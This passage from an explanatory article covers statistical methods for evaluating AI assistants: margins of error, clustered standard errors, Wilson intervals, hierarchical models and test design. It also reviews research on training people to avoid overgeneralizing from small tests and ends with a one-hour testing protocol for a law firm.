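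A modest test can also be good enough for its purpose. METR mainly wanted to know how fast time horizons were growing over several years, and its data can show that. The data are much less suited to choosing between two models released in the same month, and METR advises against using them that way.

The reply's third point is that readers drop the caveats. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note's author writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Even so, MIT Technology Review found that people often misread the chart because its measures are complicated, according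 to Newsroom America.

Cost can justify using a small number of items, or simplified tasks instead of real work. But evaluators can usually calculate the margin of error in minutes from results they already have, so cost is little reason to leave it out. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

Readers are only partly to blame for overgeneralized claims, because evaluators write the headlines and draw the charts. METR published the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, but Understanding AI found it by holding the cursor over the model's dot on METR's page. Readers can't do that with a picture of the chart in a news story.

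## Test designs and training that may reduce the error

An evaluator can get better evidence and still conclude too much from it. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how much a test design improves the evidence, and they have checked some of these calculations against real AI results. Testing whether a remedy changes what evaluators conclude requires experiments on people, and few of these experiments have used general-purpose AI.

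### Designing the test

The lawyer's test was flawed from the start because she had not decided what the answers were meant to show. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises testing companies to define in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. A law firm can do this by listing the uses it will test. If the list includes contract summaries and tax questions but not court filings, the firm can't conclude anything about court filings, however well the test goes.

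The firm should also decide whether it needs an assistant that succeeds every time or at least once in several attempts. One common measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a stricter one is the chance that all k succeed. An assistant that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in three, but only a 51% chance of three out of three. Milletarì and Kundu derive margins of error for both measures.

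For each use on the list, the firm can sample past requests at random, as an auditor samples transactions. The sample won't be perfect, because staff wrote those requests for colleagues and may phrase requests to an AI differently.

The lawyer should write down her stopping rule before she runs any queries. An assistant with a true success rate of 70% has about a 24% chance of scoring at least 80% on 20 queries. If she checks the score after ten queries and stops if it has already reached 80%, the chance that she reports such a score rises to 43%. The rule matters because she is comparing a score with a threshold. With the beta-binomial formula, she could stop whenever she liked, because her estimate would depend only on her prior and the numbers of right and wrong answers.

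She should also write down the score she expects for each use, so she can check her judgment afterwards. The International Network recommends a more formal version, called preregistration, in which a team documents and approves its experiments and a draft report before getting access to the model. These are sensible precautions, but the guidance includes no trial of whether they make evaluators' conclusions more accurate.

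If the lawyer rewrites her instructions to the assistant whenever it fails, its score on the same queries will overstate how well it handles new ones. The International Network calls the failure to use separate data for such adjustments "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of items to adjust the set-up and the rest for the final score. With 60 queries, that would leave only 12 to 18 for the score, so a small firm may do better to settle its instructions quickly on a few queries and keep the rest for the test.

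### Sixty queries

The firm can check at most 60 answers and must decide how many tasks to spread them over. The table assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.5, as in the robot example, and an average success rate of 80%. The last column shows the highest failure rate a task could have and still produce a perfect score on its items at least 5% of the time.

| Design | Effective sample size | Standard error of the average | Failure rate a perfect score on one task can hide |
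|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks, 30 queries each | 4 | 20 points | 10% |
| 12 tasks, 5 queries each | 20 | 9 points | 45% |
| 30 tasks, 2 queries each | 40 | 6 points | 78% |
| 60 tasks, 1 query each | 60 | 5 points | 95% |

Spreading the queries makes the average about four times as precise, but the firm then learns almost nothing about any single task. If the partners are deciding whether to give the assistant to every department, they need the average and should spread the queries widely. If they will use it only to summarize contracts, all 60 queries should test contract summaries.

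New tasks also take time to prepare. If preparing a task takes as much work as checking c answers, the most precise test for a given amount of work has about

√(c(1 − r)/r)

queries per task. When preparation takes as long as checking four answers and r is 0.5, the best number is two. If r is only 0.1, it is six.

The right value of r can be far from 0.5. Qiu (2026) measured it on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, consists of templates for school mathematics problems, each with many variants. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The intraclass correlation, r, was about 0.74. An evaluator who treated the 100 related problems as independent would have calculated 95% intervals that contained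 the true score only 51% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming jobs from 12 software projects. The typical correlation between results within a project was only about 0.04. Even so, a score from 40 jobs in just two projects was only about as precise as one from 26 jobs drawn at random. If results within each of the firm's tasks were as weakly correlated, two tasks of 30 queries each would have an effective size of 28 instead of 4, and twelve tasks of five queries each would have one of 52.

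An evaluator who doesn't know r can therefore spread the queries. This helps a lot if r is high and doesn't make the average worse if r is zero. She may also be able to estimate r from earlier results. In Qiu's SWE-bench data, results from only three earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision from using two projects, with a median error of 1%. Most predictions were within about 13% of the measured value. But the correlation varied between systems, so an estimate from one assistant may not apply to another.

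The problem is easier when the assistant has only a few uses. If the firm has exactly twelve kinds of work and tests all of them, it doesn't have to guess how the assistant would do on untested kinds. With five queries for each kind, the standard error falls from 9 points to less than 4, provided that the firm weights each kind by its share of the work. Qiu found a similar effect when 40 programming jobs, drawn from eight of the ten projects large enough to supply five each, gave slightly more precise scores than 40 jobs drawn at random.

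The firm should report the results by task, because an average of 80% can hide a task on which the assistant always fails. But a score based on five questions can mislead. Even if the assistant's true success rate were 80% on every one of the twelve tasks, there would be a 51% chance that it got two or fewer answers right out of five on at least one task. The firm should report such a result as "2 out of 5" rather than "40%", and ask more questions before telling a department that the assistant can't do its work.

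### Analysing the results

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators treat their questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions and report a standard error with every score. When questions come in groups, Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts the average score from each answer's score, adds up the differences within each group, squares each group's total and adds the squares. The evaluator then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of questions. If a group's answers tend to be all right or all wrong, its differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

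Accounting for questions that share a passage can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's analysis of Anthropic models, its clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Imagine that the firm gives two assistants the same 60 queries, each from a different task. Both get the same 45 right, the first alone gets another eight, and the second alone gets another two, so the first leads by 10 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is 6.7 points if calculated from the two totals alone. The paired comparison lowers it to 5.1 because it removes the effect of queries that are easy or hard for both assistants, but the evidence that the first is better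 is still borderline.

Asking the same question several times also helps, but less than asking new ones. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of independent questions halves the variance.

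Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this approximation fails in small tests. For the lawyer's ten right answers out of ten, it gives a success rate of 100% with no margin of error. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval (1927), which many free calculators offer. The Wilson interval for ten out of ten runs from 72% to 100%.

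In simulations with 100 independent questions, normal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. This error is fairly small, but it grows in smaller tests. With small grouped samples, even Miller's clustered standard errors were too small, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups came close to its target. The comparison favoured that method because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried data that did not match the assumptions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as reliable as the normal ones.

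Qiu's data show a similar weakness in a related method, which repeatedly resamples whole groups from the test to see how much the score varies. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 programming jobs came from two projects, and never when all 40 came from one. A test with only one project contains no information about how projects differ, so the evaluator has to get that information elsewhere.

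Hierarchical models can use such outside information as well as results from similar tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The software gives a range of plausible success rates for each task as well as for the average. In their example, a developer wants to act if a model scores above 25% on a test of a dangerous ability. A score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than 25.1%, so the developer should estimate the probability that the true rate is above 25%.

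*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped varied with the amount of data a quarter as much as estimates made by resampling whole groups. This stability is useful, but a hierarchical estimate can stay steady even when the shared average behind it is a poor guide.

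NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidance on design and analysis. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. One model can be clearly better than another on the benchmark's questions without being clearly better on the wider set. The hierarchical method they demonstrate on 22 models and three benchmarks often gives narrower margins of error than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

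Evaluators can also use their analysis to decide whether to repeat a question or ask a new one. According to NIST's summary of the report, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their success varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore learn less from repeating a table question than from repeating a logic question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty ratings. Either the writers misjudged their questions or different things are hard for the models, and both are reasons not to rely on human difficulty ratings.

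NIST's other document covers the whole process, from choosing benchmarks to reporting results. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released it as a draft in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March. The International Network's July guidance builds on that draft but expressly leaves out how to interpret results, the step where evaluators overgeneralize.

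Software now does most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that uses decades-old methods to calculate clustered errors and paired comparisons directly from lists of test results. The calculations are well supported, but it is unknown whether a manager who reads the resulting interval will draw a more modest conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a similar tool for small tests. Its developers ask whether users would ignore even accurate margins of error, but they did not run a user study to find out.

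### Training in statistical reasoning

The best evidence that training can help predates modern AI. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reports four experiments on teaching the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to be closer to the population they come from. In the first experiment, some participants read a four-page explanation that used an urn of red and blue gumballs. Others saw how to apply the law to three everyday problems, and another group received both kinds of training.

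All participants then wrote answers to 18 problems. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day and wins on the right-hand one. An old man who has played both for years tells him it is fixed. Keith decides the old man is wrong. A good answer points out that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man. The researchers scored each answer by whether it used statistical reasoning and, if so, whether it used it correctly.

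Both kinds of training made statistical answers more common and better. Participants used statistical reasoning in roughly four out of ten answers without training and roughly six out of ten with both kinds. The three solved problems all concerned measurable things, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with problems about personal impressions.

That transfer matters because evaluators often judge AI by impression. Fong and colleagues describe earlier work in which most people reasoned statistically about lotteries, but only about a quarter of answers were statistical for questions such as whether to choose a college course after visiting one class. Trying an assistant for ten minutes is closer to the class visit, so evaluators may not reason statistically about it.

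The effect of training can last at least two weeks. Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested people after that interval and found that they did as well as immediately after training on the kind of problem they had practised. On another kind, they did worse than immediately after training but still better than untrained people. Ploger and Wilson (1991) replied in *Statistical Reasoning* that the improvement was statistically significant but that most college students still did not apply the training to the problems.

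Longer education may do more. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, report large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine, but a firm can't give its staff several years of study before they choose an assistant. In another of the 1986 experiments, researchers telephoned students from a statistics course, presenting the call as an unrelated survey about sports, and found that the course could improve their reasoning even there. This is encouraging because nobody reminds a buyer about sample size during a product demonstration, whereas the test instructions in the first experiment did remind participants.

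For AI, training of this kind would address only part of the error. It should make the lawyer less impressed by ten right answers, but it could also encourage her to trust a thousand right answers about contract law as evidence about tax law. Some of Fong and colleagues' problems compared a small sample with a large one from a related but different group, but people can't learn from the law of large numbers how closely two of an AI system's abilities are related.

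### Teaching people where a system fails

Another approach is teaching users about a particular system. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues described a method that finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in a sentence, and users practise on examples with feedback. In an experiment on spotting traffic lights in poor-quality road images, this training raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by about 5%. It did not clearly help when people answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT. The method therefore has much less support for the general-purpose assistants that most evaluators now judge than for a narrow image-recognition system.

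Training evaluators to recognize an AI's failures also requires someone to find those failures first. A developer can do that for a system that identifies traffic lights, because the task is fixed and there are thousands of labelled images. A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, and an update can make what evaluators learned about it wrong.

General advice about AI is not enough to reduce the error. Brief training in using GPT-4 did not help the Boston Consulting Group consultants with the misleading case, perhaps because learning to get good answers from a system also makes people more confident in it where it is weak.

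### Showing accuracy by task

A simpler remedy is to show people how accurate a system is on each kind of work. Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested this in 2023, again with narrow classifiers. Their 225 participants used AI to detect fake reviews or to classify satellite images and birds, and some saw short descriptions of how well the AI did on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was better than they were.

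For general-purpose systems, Morris and colleagues propose a *jaggedness profile*, a chart that compares a model with people on each of several abilities. They describe three ways to list those abilities. A list of ten or twenty cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, fits on one page, but users may not know which ones their work needs. A list of practical skills is easier to understand, but one European catalogue contains about 14,000. A list based on what people use AI for would be the most relevant to policy, but it would keep changing.

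Morris and colleagues, whose profile is so far only a proposal, also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one users perceive. This would test overgeneralizing directly. Researchers could ask users to predict a model's accuracy on 50 tasks, show half of the users its results on 25 of them, and ask everyone to predict the other 25 again. If seeing the results helps, those users' predictions for the other 25 tasks should become more accurate, not just lower.

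Even a rough accuracy figure could have helped participants in the experiment with grammar, travel and picture tasks, who started each task with little idea of how accurate the AI was. But people who read the diagram tool's error rate adjusted their bids too little, so a figure alone may not be enough. A display might work better if users had to predict each result before seeing it, but nobody has tested that combination.

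Researchers have mostly tried to reduce this error in people judging general-purpose AI by changing how the system is presented. For example, describing it as a black box led fewer people to use it for everything. Such changes take little effort, but they can also make people more cautious about a system that deserves their trust. Showing people better evidence avoids this drawback, at least in principle, because it can either raise or lower their trust.

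### A protocol for one hour and no statistician

The lawyer can do a useful test in an hour if she limits herself to twelve queries, one from each of twelve kinds of work. Below, "tested" means that researchers have compared results with and without the step, and each entry lists who or what they tested it on. None of these researchers tested the whole protocol.

1. **Read a worked example about small samples (5 minutes).** The slot machine problem will do. *Tested on students with everyday problems, not on people judging AI.*

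2. **Write down the claim and list twelve kinds of work it should cover (5 minutes).** Include some that seem too easy to need testing. If the firm has more than twelve kinds, draw twelve at random. *Untested on people.*

3. **Draw one past request of each kind at random (10 minutes).** Use finished requests, so that a colleague's checked answer is already on file. *Tested on benchmark data, where spreading items over more sources made scores more precise. Untested on people.*

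4. **Predict each result and commit to stopping after twelve (5 minutes).** For each request, write down the chance that the assistant will get it right. *Untested on people judging AI.*

5. **Run each request once, in a new conversation, and compare the answer with the one on file (25 minutes).** Look up every citation. Don't judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. *The problem is well tested, but this remedy is not.*

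6. **Put the number of right answers into a Wilson interval calculator (5 minutes).** Ten out of twelve gives a range from 55% to 95%. Even twelve out of twelve is compatible with a success rate of 76%. *Tested in simulations, where the interval was more accurate than the usual one. Untested as a way to change anyone's mind.*

7. **Compare the results with the predictions, then write one sentence that covers only the work on the list (5 minutes).** Name the version of the assistant and the date. Don't conclude from twelve clean answers that serious errors are rare. One failure is a reason to draw five more requests of that kind before ruling the assistant out for it. *Untested.*
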